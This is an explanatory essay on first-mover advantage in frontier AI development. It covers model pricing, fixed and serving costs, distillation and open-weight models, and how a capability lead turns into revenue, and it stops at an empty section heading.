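# First-mover advantage in frontier AI development and the incentive to keep improving models

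## Frontier models, their costs and the argument about leads

A frontier developer is a company whose best artificial intelligence (AI) model is at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the leading American examples. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and other data and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. A follower is a developer whose best model trails the frontier and who benefits from what the leader has already done. The leader's capability lead is the gap between their models, which people often express as the number of months the follower needs to catch up.

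While a lead lasts, customers who want the most capable model can buy it only from the leader, which can charge well above the cost of serving them. This surplus is called a rent, and it lasts only until rivals can match the model. A firm's first-mover advantage is the extra profit it earns by releasing a product first instead of later. A common argument holds that this advantage is what keeps AI models improving. According to this argument, profits from one lead pay for the next model, so cheap imitation removes the reason to build it.

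### What a frontier developer sells

Most frontier developers keep their best models on computers that they own or rent, and sell access. One way they do this is by subscription, with a flat monthly fee for use up to some limit. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. The more expensive plans include more use, and the $500 plan adds a faster mode for some of the company's newest models. Anthropic's Max plan allows five times the weekly use of its Pro plan, and its Ultra plan allows ten times. Pro subscribers must buy separate credits to use Fable, Anthropic's most capable family of models, while Max and Ultra subscribers may use up to half of their weekly allowance on it.

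The other way is metered access, mostly for businesses and programmers. The customer's software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the developer charges by the token, the piece of text that a model processes. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters or three-quarters of a word per token. The developer charges for both input tokens, which the customer supplies, and output tokens, which the model generates. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens as internal working before the visible answer. OpenAI does not show these as answer text but bills them as output.

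Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Suppose a customer submits a 3,000-word contract (about 4,000 tokens), and the model uses 5,000 reasoning tokens before writing a 300-word summary (about 400 tokens). The input costs 3.2 cents. The output costs 21.6 cents, of which 20 cents is for reasoning and 1.6 cents is for the summary, so the whole request costs about 25 cents.

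### Fixed costs and serving costs

Part of that 25 cents covers the serving cost, which is the time on expensive chips, electricity and data centre upkeep needed to answer the request. The total serving cost rises with every request. The rest of the 25 cents can go towards the fixed cost, which is what the developer spent on research and training before it could sell anything. The fixed cost is the same whether the model attracts a thousand customers or a hundred million.

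*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists the main fixed costs as computing power for training, datasets, skilled staff, and energy and other infrastructure. It adds a much smaller intermediate cost for adapting a model to a particular customer. An outside estimate at the time put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at over $100 million. Spending has since grown far beyond that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, a total that does not separate research from serving.

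The final training run is only part of the fixed cost of a model. Developers try many designs and training methods first, and most of these attempts never reach a customer. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and research costs were the main reason they were still unprofitable that April. Serving costs are harder to estimate. Vipra and Korinek judged that a single request costs little, but noted that a model is commercially useful only if it can handle very many requests, perhaps millions a day for one business.

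A little algebra shows why the split matters. Let *F* be the fixed cost, *c* the cost of serving a million tokens, *p* the price of a million tokens, and *q* the number of millions that the developer sells before the model is obsolete. The developer recovers its fixed cost only if

(*p* − *c*) × *q* ≥ *F*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer spends $2 billion to build a model, which costs $5 per million tokens to serve and sells for $25. Each million tokens contributes $20 toward the fixed cost, so the developer breaks even after selling 100 trillion tokens. A rival then releases an equally good model with the same serving cost, but spends only $200 million to build it because it copied much of the work. If competition pushes the price down to $10, each million tokens contributes only $5. The original developer then has to sell 400 trillion tokens to break even, while the rival has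 to sell 40 trillion. If the price falls to $5, neither company recovers any of its fixed cost, however much it sells.

Copying would do far less harm if nearly all the cost of a frontier model lay in serving it, because a copier has to pay for chips and electricity too. A copier avoids the cost of discovery, including the leader's failed experiments, but still has to pay for its own training run.

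The leader keeps selling its model when the price falls to $10, because the $2 billion is already spent and any price above $5 still brings in something. The damage comes later, when the company is deciding whether to spend another $2 billion and expects the price to fall again. The dispute over imitation is therefore mainly about future models.

### Distillation and open-weight models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The stronger model is known as the teacher and the weaker one as the student (Toner, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). In the simplest case, the student's developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts and uses the replies as training data. In another variant, which Seetharaman and Arámburo described for Reuters, the teacher grades the student's answers. Google researchers developed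 the original technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, to pack the knowledge of a large model into a small one. The method itself is legitimate. Google distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash series, and academics distil commercial models for research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates such authorised uses from "adversarial" distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026). In adversarial distillation, an outsider replicates a model's core capabilities without necessarily replicating its safety measures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale, and says it lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Toner cautions that distillation cannot copy a whole model. It lets a follower speed up or skip some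 phases of its own development, but the follower still has to do the rest.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download them and run the model on suitable hardware. The weights are the numbers that training produces. For today's leading models they fill a file of perhaps several terabytes, which closed developers guard as their most valuable property. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models in July 2023, free for research and commercial use. Once the weights are public, any company with the right chips can sell access to the model. Because these hosts have no training bill to recover, competition among them tends to push the price towards the serving cost. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Artzi notes that open-weight models differ from open-source software, to which they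 are often compared, in who pays. Volunteers can give their labour to a software project, but training a model also takes a great deal of hardware and energy, which somebody has to buy.

An open-weight model need not be distilled from another developer's model, and a distilled model can stay closed. The argument about leads applies most strongly when a follower distils a closed model and then publishes the weights. Anyone can then use capabilities that one company paid to develop, at close to the cost of serving them. Artzi writes that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

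### The argument in four premises

A compact statement of the argument appears in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in favour of sanctions. American laboratories invest billions in training and try to recoup the money through subscriptions and API fees, and that plan works only if the capabilities they sell are "meaningfully proprietary". OpenAI made a related complaint to Congress in February 2026, when, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported, it accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of efforts to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Two months later a White House memo, which the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* covers, described industrial distillation as undermining American research and development. Set out in full, the reasoning needs four premises:

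1. A capability lead earns rents.
2. Those rents repay and motivate investment in better models.
3. Imitation shortens the lead or shrinks the rents.
4. No other motive or source of money fills the gap.

The conclusion is that weakening the first-mover advantage ends investment in capability, or sharply cuts it.

A capability lead earns rents only if customers notice that one model is better and care enough to pay more for it. A higher score on a test of little use to anyone is a kind of capability lead, but it doesn't earn rents.

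Rents that a company has already collected can pay for its next model, but its incentive to build that model comes from the rents it expects to collect. A company that is rich from its last model can still lack this incentive if it expects rivals to copy the next one within weeks. A company that has the incentive but not the money has to persuade investors to fund the model.

Imitation can reduce the rents from a lead by shortening it or by lowering what it earns each month. Suppose a lead brings in $500 million a month above serving costs and lasts eight months, for a total of $4 billion. A copy of equal quality that arrives after four months cuts the total to $2 billion. A weaker but much cheaper copy that arrives on the first day and halves the monthly figure for all eight months also cuts the total to $2 billion. Michael Kratsios described this weaker kind of copy in the White House memo,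 writing that foreign distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models and instead make similar ones to sell for less. The essay *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* captures the same effect in a simple model where a closed developer's revenue depends on the gap in value between its own model and the best open one. In that model, news that a much better open model is coming lowers what the developer stands to gain from an upgrade.

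The conclusion depends on the premise about other motives and other sources of money, which is easy to leave out. If rents from a lead were only one of several reasons to invest, the other reasons would remain after those rents were lost. A company might keep improving its models with investors' money or profits from another business, or a government might pay.

People also draw three different conclusions from these premises. The strongest is that developers stop training more capable models because no single company can expect to get its money back. A milder one is that developers continue but spend less, or start later, than they would with a longer lead. The third is that investment moves elsewhere. A company might put its money into applications and distribution instead of better models, or keep its best models for itself and a few selected customers, a possibility that Epoch AI raises.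 The spending might also pass to a different company, a government or another country.

Evidence for one version of the argument can be useless for another. A developer that announces a bigger training run a month after a rival copied its last model has not stopped investing. It may still be investing less than it would have if nobody had copied the model, but nobody can observe what it would have spent. If a laboratory shuts down its work on frontier models and a competitor takes over its researchers and chips, the investment has only moved, even though the shutdown looks like evidence of a decline. A price cut in response to a cheap rival shows that rents have shrunk, but not what the company will do about its next model. Much of the political case concerns American leadership in particular, which could suffer even if worldwide spending on AI research never fell.

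People who want faster progress care whether the argument is right because, if it is, unchecked copying deprives the research they want of resources. Some of them, such as the investor Tunguz, instead expect competition from copies to push the leaders to keep improving. People who want slower progress care because the same reasoning implies that copying slows it, since expecting open models to improve can weaken a company's incentive to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* makes a similar argument about rival states, which have less reason to race for a lead that others can easily steal.

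## What first-mover advantage means

In the early 1980s, business schools taught that companies should try to enter new markets first. Lieberman and Montgomery popularised the term "first-mover advantage" in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), where they also asked for evidence that the advantage was real. In a later chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), they defined it as the benefit a firm gains by entering a new market early. That benefit can be profit, market share or survival. Most studies measure market share because it is the easiest to observe, but the argument about AI investment concerns profit. A developer can win a large share of users by giving its model away and still have no money to develop the next one.

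The definition implies a comparison. Let π₁ be a firm's profit on a product that it releases first, and π₂ the profit that the same firm would have made on the same product if a rival had released an equivalent before it. The first-mover advantage is

π₁ − π₂.

Suppose a developer earns $3 billion above its serving costs from a model it releases before any rival. If a rival had released one first, the developer might still have earned $1.8 billion from customers who like its software or already subscribe. Its first-mover advantage is then the difference, $1.2 billion.

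Nobody can observe how a pioneer's business would have fared if it had not pioneered, so most studies compare pioneers with followers instead. That comparison misleads if stronger firms are more likely to go first. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports that Cirik and Makadok proposed in 2023 to address this by estimating the unobserved outcome.

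### The sources of the advantage

Lieberman and Montgomery's "First-Mover Advantages" (1988) traced the advantage to three sources: technological leadership, control of scarce assets and buyers' switching costs. They added network effects ten years later. They distrust any claim of first-mover advantage that does not name the mechanism behind it.

A firm has technological leadership when it knows how to make something that its rivals do not. It can protect that knowledge with patents or secrecy, or stay ahead by gaining experience faster. In frontier AI, the equivalent is a better model and the unpublished methods behind it. Vipra and Korinek describe how Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, but by 2023 OpenAI would not disclose even the size of GPT-4, citing competition as one reason. This advantage looks strong for a few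 months and weak after that. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010) explains that technological leadership is hard to keep where progress is rapid, because rivals get more chances to leapfrog the pioneer.

A short lead can still be valuable to a firm that keeps renewing it. Samsung was first with successive generations of DRAM, a kind of computer memory chip. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, it earned high profits at the start of each generation, when it faced little price competition, and reinvested them to stay ahead in the next. The argument about AI leads assumes the same cycle, though even Samsung needed a lot of outside money to build the skills that started it.

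An early firm can also secure scarce assets that later firms will need, such as raw materials or good locations. A frontier developer needs chips, data centres, training data and experienced researchers. In 2023, when cloud servers were in short supply, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Vipra and Korinek add that a new entrant had to hire at least some of its staff from the leaders, usually at higher pay. But these assets tend to go to companies with money or a large existing business, whether or not they were first. Google trained its models on chips it had designed itself and already held vast amounts of data from its other services. Researchers who change jobs also take their know-how with them. According to Lieberman's entry, securing resources early seldom gives a firm a large advantage. In AI, the advantage is probably large against a start-up with little capital but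 small against a big technology company.

Lieberman and Montgomery also count a place in customers' minds as a scarce asset, potentially the most important one. They cite a study of discount grocers in Trondheim, Norway, where the pioneer kept its advantage even though rival chains had very similar stores. The AI equivalent is a product name people use for the whole category, as many do with ChatGPT.

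A switching cost is the money, time or trouble it takes a customer to move to another supplier. It can come from staff training, the buyer's skill with one product, or contract terms that reward loyalty, such as frequent-flyer programmes. Someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions has very low switching costs. A company that has built software around one model has to rewrite its instructions, test the results again and reconnect its data when it switches to another. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek thought it unclear how easily such companies could switch. Some avoid depending on a single supplier. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from several developers.

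A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable as more people use it. Conversations with a chatbot can supply training data that improves it, and people write more tutorials for a popular model. Vipra and Korinek considered these effects minor compared with the savings from spreading a fixed cost over many customers.

### How early use can hold a customer

Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how using an AI model creates switching costs. In the first period, an established developer sets a licence fee and chooses how open to be, meaning how much information, tooling and legal permission it gives to businesses that adapt its AI model. One such business, the deployer, adapts it for its own users and learns to do so more cheaply. In the second period, a new developer offers a competing AI model, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

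A deployer that has already adapted the established developer's model can adapt it again at lower cost, which gives that developer an advantage over an entrant. The advantage shrinks if the established developer publishes tools and settings that the deployer can reuse with the entrant's model. Suppose adapting either model from scratch costs $1 million. Experience saves the deployer $400,000 if it stays, and published material saves it $100,000 if it switches. Staying then costs $600,000 and switching costs $900,000, so the entrant has to charge at least $300,000 less to win the customer. If the established developer had published enough to save the deployer $350,000, the entrant would need a discount of only $50,000.

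The established developer's best strategy depends on how much the deployer learns. If the deployer learns little, keeping it as a customer would cost too much, so the developer opens up fully to encourage use, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave in the second period. If the deployer learns more, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness, so that the rival's model stays expensive to adapt. If the deployer learns a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to encourage heavy early use and can be more open again, because the deployer's experience now keeps it from leaving. In this last case, a first mover gives up early income to earn more later, so its early profits understate its advantage.

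An established developer has more difficulty keeping customers whose experience is also useful with rivals' AI models, as an extension of the theoretical model shows. The theoretical model also holds the quality of AI models fixed, so it can't be used to estimate how much better a rival's AI model must be before an experienced customer leaves. In frontier AI, customers often leave because a rival's model is better.

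### What people confuse it with

A first-mover advantage is an advantage that comes from being first, which is different from having the best product today. Remington Rand sold the first commercial mainframe computer in 1951. IBM entered the market in 1953 and dominated it by 1955, so being first cannot explain its lead. Similarly, Anthropic launched its Claude chatbot after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so any lead that Claude models have gained since does not come from opening the market. Anthropic can still be a first mover in a narrower sense each time it is first to sell a new level of capability.

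A first-mover advantage also does not require a winner-take-all market, where one firm ends up with nearly all the customers. Among American money market funds, being early helped, but no fund took the whole market. A study by Makadok, cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, found that first movers had an average market share of 29.2 percent, second movers 19.2 percent and third movers 5.7 percent. Firms can also dominate a market without being first, as Google and Facebook did. Vipra and Korinek argued that the most capable AI models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can serve the market more cheaply than several. Their argument relied mainly on high fixed costs and low serving costs, which favour the largest producer whether or not it was first.

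In game theory, moving first means committing to a choice that rivals observe before they make their own. The standard example is Heinrich von Stackelberg's model, in which two firms decide how much to produce. Suppose each unit costs $10 to make and the market price is $130 minus the total number of units that both firms sell. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 40 units, the price is $50 and each earns $1,600. If one firm instead commits to 60 units before the other decides, the second firm's best reply is 30 units, because producing more would lower the price enough to reduce its profit. The price is then $40, the first firm earns $1,800 and the second earns $900.

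The first firm gains only because it cannot reverse its decision. Its product is no better and reaches customers no sooner. A developer that signs a binding contract for an enormous data centre before its rivals decide how much to build is moving first in Stackelberg's sense, even if its current model is second best. Commitment does not always help. When firms with slightly different products choose prices instead of quantities, the second to choose usually earns more, because it can undercut a price its rival can no longer change.

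### The advantages of coming second

Followers benefit from the pioneer's spending and learn from its mistakes. The pioneer teaches customers what the product is for, and its research shows others what works. Mansfield's research, summarised by Lieberman and Montgomery, found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's costs, and that they had duplicated 60 percent of those innovations within four years. Knowledge spreads when employees change jobs, researchers publish and competitors take products apart. Agarwal and Gort studied 46 major innovations and found that the average wait before a competitor entered fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

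In AI research, much of the second mover's saving comes from knowing that something is possible. Suppose there are five plausible ways to give a model a new ability, each costs $200 million to try, and only one works. A pioneer that tries them in random order needs three attempts on average, which cost $600 million. A follower that finds out which one worked spends $200 million. The follower also avoids the pioneer's risk that none of the five will work. It gets part of this benefit even if the pioneer publishes nothing, because releasing a model with the new ability shows that the problem can be solved.

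### How long the advantage lasts

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) provides the best-known evidence against lasting first-mover advantages. Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from sewing machines to personal computers, using articles and books written as each category was forming. In the 36 categories where they could measure pioneers' performance, 47 percent of pioneers had failed, meaning they no longer sold the product under the original brand. Pioneers had an average market share of 10 percent, and 11 percent still led their category. In categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for five years.

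Earlier studies had put pioneers' average market share at around 30 percent, while Golder and Tellis found 10 percent in their own sample. They traced much of the difference to the earlier studies' databases, which left out failed firms and relied on companies to describe themselves. In one widely used database, 52 percent of businesses called themselves pioneers. Leaving the failed firms out of Golder and Tellis's sample raises the average share to 19 percent.

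Golder and Tellis also looked at early leaders, the firms with the largest share when a category first began to grow quickly. These firms entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8 percent of them failed, their average share was 28 percent, and more than half still led. The comparison slightly overstates their advantage, because a firm had to succeed before it could count as an early leader. Lieberman and Montgomery object that the results also depend on where one draws the boundaries of a market. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant to copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery regard it as the pioneer of plain-paper copying.

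Being first affects profits differently from market share. Boulding and Christen found in 2003 that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. AI developers sell each model for months or a few years, well within that period. A firm could therefore recover its investment in each model even if it eventually lost the market.

Surveys of research managers give more direct evidence on whether a firm can recover the cost of an invention. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. The laboratories protected the profits from their inventions with patents, secrecy, lead time, and their own marketing and manufacturing strengths. In most industries they emphasised patents least and relied more on secrecy and lead time. An earlier survey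 by Levin and colleagues also found lead time and accumulated experience important in many industries, and patents important in fewer. Both surveys record what managers believed, and neither covers software companies like today's AI developers. They still support the idea that a head start can be a firm's main protection, in which case its length matters a great deal.

### The pace of technology and of market growth

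Suarez and Lanzolla argued in 2005 that a first-mover advantage depends mainly on how fast the technology improves and how fast the market grows. When technology changes slowly, a late entrant has little to offer that the pioneer does not already sell. When the market grows slowly, the pioneer can reach new customers before competitors do. A pioneer therefore has the best chance of a lasting advantage when both are slow, and the worst when both are fast. A 2016 study described in UCLA Anderson Review supports their claim about technology. It found that European firms that pioneered second-generation mobile phone networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

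A pioneer's advantage also depends on how much customers' tastes differ. Lieberman and Montgomery note that newcomers can easily overtake a pioneer when most buyers agree on which product is better. Where tastes differ, as with soft drinks, each brand can keep its loyal customers. Buyers of AI models differ over style and price, but they broadly agree that a model that makes fewer coding mistakes is better.

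Vipra and Korinek applied Suarez and Lanzolla's framework to AI in 2023. They expected the market to grow quickly but considered technological change relatively slow, with occasional jumps. They thought recent progress might have come more from turning research into products than from better technology. They therefore predicted that a leader could keep its advantage only by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution. They added that if models could ever improve themselves, change would be fast and sustained, and a leader would have to invest even more, including in research.

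The prediction about spending has held up well, as shown by Anthropic's enormous commitments to buy computing power. The three companies that Vipra and Korinek named as makers of the most capable models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are also still at the frontier. Their description of the technology has held up poorly, because new models have replaced old ones every few months and the lead has changed hands among the three. Frontier AI now looks like a market where technology and demand both grow fast, and Suarez and Lanzolla's framework predicts that being first in such a market will not protect a company for long. Large, continuing investment may explain better than order of entry why the same companies remain near the top.

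Vipra and Korinek also linked Meta's policy of releasing open-weight models to its position as a latecomer. That link has since weakened. Xu and colleagues note that OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 while keeping its flagship models closed, and that Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without publishing the weights.

### ChatGPT and the first reasoning model

Whether OpenAI was a first mover with ChatGPT in November 2022 depends on the market. A first mover is usually defined as the company with the first commercial product. OpenAI meets that definition in language models, since Vipra and Korinek credit it with being the first to commercialise models based on the transformer design, which Google researchers had invented. It was not first in public chatbots, because Meta had put BlenderBot 3 online for American users three months earlier. ChatGPT fits Golder and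 Tellis's description of an early leader better than their description of a pioneer.

By mid-2023 OpenAI was the clear market leader, although Google's best model had come close to GPT-4 in capability, so technological leadership explains only part of its position. Switching costs explain little, because people could try another chatbot for free. OpenAI's advantage most likely came from ChatGPT being the name people knew. OpenAI had paid for that recognition by offering free access, even though each conversation cost it perhaps a few cents. ChatGPT's early success therefore shows an advantage in users but not necessarily in profit.

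OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, is a clearer example of technological leadership. It was the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. Like a new memory chip from Samsung, it started a new generation within an existing market, since people used it through the same subscriptions and API as OpenAI's other models. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive position, but the release still showed that the approach worked. About four months after the preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1.

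OpenAI's first-mover advantage from o1 is the extra profit it made during those months, plus what it later earned from customers who came for o1 and stayed. This doesn't include all the income from o1, because OpenAI already had a very large number of users in 2024, and many of them would have paid for its reasoning model even if a rival had released one first.

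## How a capability lead becomes revenue

The argument about leads starts from the premise that a capability lead earns rents. How much a leader can charge depends on what else its customers could buy, so its rents depend on the rival's model as well as its own. In the simplest case, two models differ only in quality and all buyers want the same thing.

### The price of being better

Suppose the leader's model is worth $10 per task to every buyer and the follower's is worth $6. Both cost $1 per task to serve. The follower will cut its price as far as $1 to win business, and a buyer who pays $1 for a model worth $6 gains $5. The leader has to offer a deal at least as good, so it can charge up to $5 for its $10 model. After paying the $1 serving cost, it keeps $4 per task.

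In general, let *v*₁ be the value of the leader's model to a buyer, *v*₂ the value of the follower's, *c* the cost of serving either one, and *p* the leader's price. Buyers choose the leader's model as long as

*v*₁ − *p* ≥ *v*₂ − *c*.

The highest price the leader can charge is therefore

*p* = *c* + (*v*₁ − *v*₂),

and its rent on each task is *v*₁ − *v*₂.

If the follower improves its model until it is worth $9, the leader can charge only $2 and keeps $1, even though its own model is no worse than before. If the leader then doubles the value of its model to $20 while the follower reaches $19, the leader still keeps $1. The rent depends on the gap between the two models, not on how capable the better one is. Buyers get most of the benefit when both models improve. They gain $5 per task at the start, $8 once the follower's model is worth $9, and $18 after both models improve.

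The follower in this example sells nothing, yet its model limits what the leader can charge. Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A follower's small market share is therefore poor evidence that it does the leader no harm. A follower can also lower the price the leader can charge by cutting its own costs instead of improving quality. If the follower in the first example could serve its model for 20 cents, the most the leader could charge would fall from $5 to $4.20.

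### Why old capabilities get cheap

The price of one level of capability can fall sharply while the price of the newest model stays the same. Suppose that in the first year the models are again worth $10 and $6, and the leader charges $5. In the second year the leader releases a model worth $14, and the follower matches the one worth $10. Two companies now sell the $10 capability, and competition pushes its price down to $1. The leader's new model is still worth $4 more than the follower's, so the leader can charge $5 for it. A buyer who wants the same work done as last year pays 80 percent less, while the leader earns as much per task as before.

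*The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites a finding by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the price of a million tokens at the level of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, fell from $60 in 2021 to 6 cents in 2024, or about tenfold each year. It also cites an estimate by Epoch AI that a fixed level of capability gets about 13 times cheaper every year. Some of this decline comes from better chips and more efficient models, which lower the cost of serving a model, and some comes from competition, which lowers the markup over that cost. The prices alone don't show how much each contributed.

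The newest models have not become cheaper nearly that fast. Anthropic cut the price of Fable by a fifth with its latest version. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September 2026 at twice the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Kitson reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Two days later, Astra accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI models through the software company Vercel's AI Gateway, which passes requests from applications to many developers' models.

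Customers replace models quickly. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that 81 percent of the tokens on the company's gateway in July went to models added in the previous six months. Cawley's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports that by November, the half-life of a model in Vercel's data was six weeks.

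Nicolas argues that the premium lasts because it keeps moving to a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI release models about every eight weeks, roughly half the time open-weight developers need to catch up. A leader that stopped improving its models would lose most of its premium within months, which is a strong reason to continue. It also means developers have only a short time to recover each model's cost.

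### Easy and hard tasks

In practice, buyers and their tasks vary. Suppose customers have 100 tasks, of which 70 are easy and 30 are hard. The leader's and follower's models do the easy tasks equally well, so neither developer can charge more than the $1 serving cost. On a hard task, the leader's model is worth $15 and the follower's $10, so the leader can charge $5 more than the follower's $1 price, or $6. The leader does best to charge $6 and leave the easy tasks to the follower, because charging $1 would win it all the work but no profit. It then handles 30 percent of the tasks and collects $180 of the $250 that customers spend, or 72 percent.

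Buyers seem to divide their work this way. According to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, developers increasingly use cheap open-weight models for easier tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that in September both open and closed models could do tasks that would take a person up to about eight hours, while only closed models could do tasks of eight to twelve hours. The measure behind this estimate only requires a model to succeed half the time. On Vercel's gateway in July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens used for coding, but Anthropic collected more than 80 percent of the money.

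As followers' models improve, they can handle harder tasks, so a leader has to keep finding customers with tasks that those models can't yet do well.

A leader can sell to both groups by offering several models at different prices. Kitson reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol together accounted for 27 percent of OpenAI's tokens on the gateway in mid-September but 71 percent of spending on its models. But the cheaper model competes with the expensive one. In August, many of Anthropic's customers moved from Fable 5 to the newer Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token. Fable 5's share of all spending on the gateway fell from 13.2 to 4.9 percent, while Opus 5's rose to 22.5 percent. Anthropic's share of total spending barely changed, from 65 percent in July to 64 percent in August, but its best model earned much less.

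### Models with different strengths

Two developers can also earn rents at the same time if each has a better model for different work. Suppose programmers value one model at $10 per task and the other at $7, while novelists value the first at $6 and the second at $8. Each model costs $1 per task to serve. Programmers will pay up to $4 for the first model even if the second developer cuts its price to $1, and novelists will pay up to $3 for the second model even if the first developer does the same. The first developer therefore keeps its rent from programmers if a follower catches up on average but not in programming.

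*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies whether competition makes models alike. In its theoretical model, developers decide how much to invest in each capability to beat their rivals as often as possible. Developers with similar methods tend to produce similar models, but developers can specialise if they are better at improving different capabilities. In one example, each of two developers gets four times as much from investing in its own strong field as the other would, and each invests only in that field.

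They then examined LM Arena ratings for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. LM Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Developers had some lasting strengths and weaknesses relative to their overall level. Of 104 pairings of a developer with a category, such as coding or creative writing, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. But developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. Each additional 10 points of gap before a release was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement.

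Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap in overall rating between the top model and the tenth fell by 53 percent, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 100-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64 percent of the time.

If the leaders' rents followed these ratings, those rents should have shrunk by half or more. The ratings are probably a poor guide to what businesses will pay, because a vote on a chat answer measures something quite different from how well a model handles a day of programming. Two models can look nearly equal to voters when only one of them can finish the job. Raman and colleagues caution that differences in ratings may not carry over to practical use.

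### The cost of failed attempts

A model that costs less per attempt can cost more per finished task. Let *p* be the price of one attempt, *h* the cost of checking the result, and *s* the share of attempts that succeed. A buyer who keeps trying until one works needs 1/*s* attempts on average, so each success costs

(*p* + *h*) / *s*.

Suppose the follower charges $1 per attempt and its model succeeds half the time, while the leader's model succeeds 90% of the time. Checking each result takes $10 worth of an employee's time. A success with the follower's model then costs $22, and the leader can charge up to $9.80 per attempt before its model becomes more expensive per success. Even if the follower gave its model away, the leader could charge $8. But if software can check the results for free, a success with the follower's model costs only $2, and the leader can charge no more than $1.80.

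A cheap rival is therefore a much greater threat where checking is automatic than where people must do it. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If a task is too hard for the cheap model, trying again doesn't help. An unnoticed mistake can also cost far more than any check.

Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same task, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) therefore compares models by their estimated cost per task. In June, an open-weight model had the highest capability score at 41 percent of the budgets it examined. By the end of October the figure had fallen to 3 percent, which suggests that closed developers had begun to compete well on cheap models too. The share of tokens going to open-weight models still kept rising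 during the autumn. A general capability score may be a poor measure of how well a model does the particular jobs people choose it for.

### Scarce computing capacity

All these examples assume that each developer can serve every customer who wants its model. If capacity is limited, a developer may earn something even after a rival has matched its model. *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (2008), by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, argues more generally that inventors can profit without patents, because people can use an idea only once somebody has put it into a copy, such as a book or a machine. Copies take time and equipment to make, so the inventor, who owns the first ones, can sell them for more than they cost to produce while they are scarce. In the nineteenth century, American publishers could legally reprint English books for free, but some paid the authors for early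 proofs so that they could print first.

Customers pay for answers, and every answer takes time on a chip, so computing capacity can be scarce even though anyone who has a model's weights can copy them quickly. Suppose buyers have a million tasks a day, with values spread evenly between $0 and $10. Two developers have equally good models that cost $1 per task to serve. At a price of $1, customers would want 900,000 tasks done. If one developer has enough chips for 300,000 tasks and the other for 200,000, the price settles at $5, where customers want exactly 500,000. Both developers earn $4 per task after serving costs, although neither has a capability lead. If other companies then build enough capacity to handle all 900,000 tasks by themselves, the price falls to $1.

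Scarce capacity can soften the effect of imitation on AI developers for a while, but the income from it goes to whoever bought the most chips, which may not be the company that built the best model. A developer keeps the gain only if it owns its chips or signed a long contract before prices rose. Otherwise the shortage raises its rental price too, and much of the gain goes to its cloud provider. Boldrin and Levine also leave open whether the early income is enough to pay for the invention.

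### Prices and spending on OpenRouter

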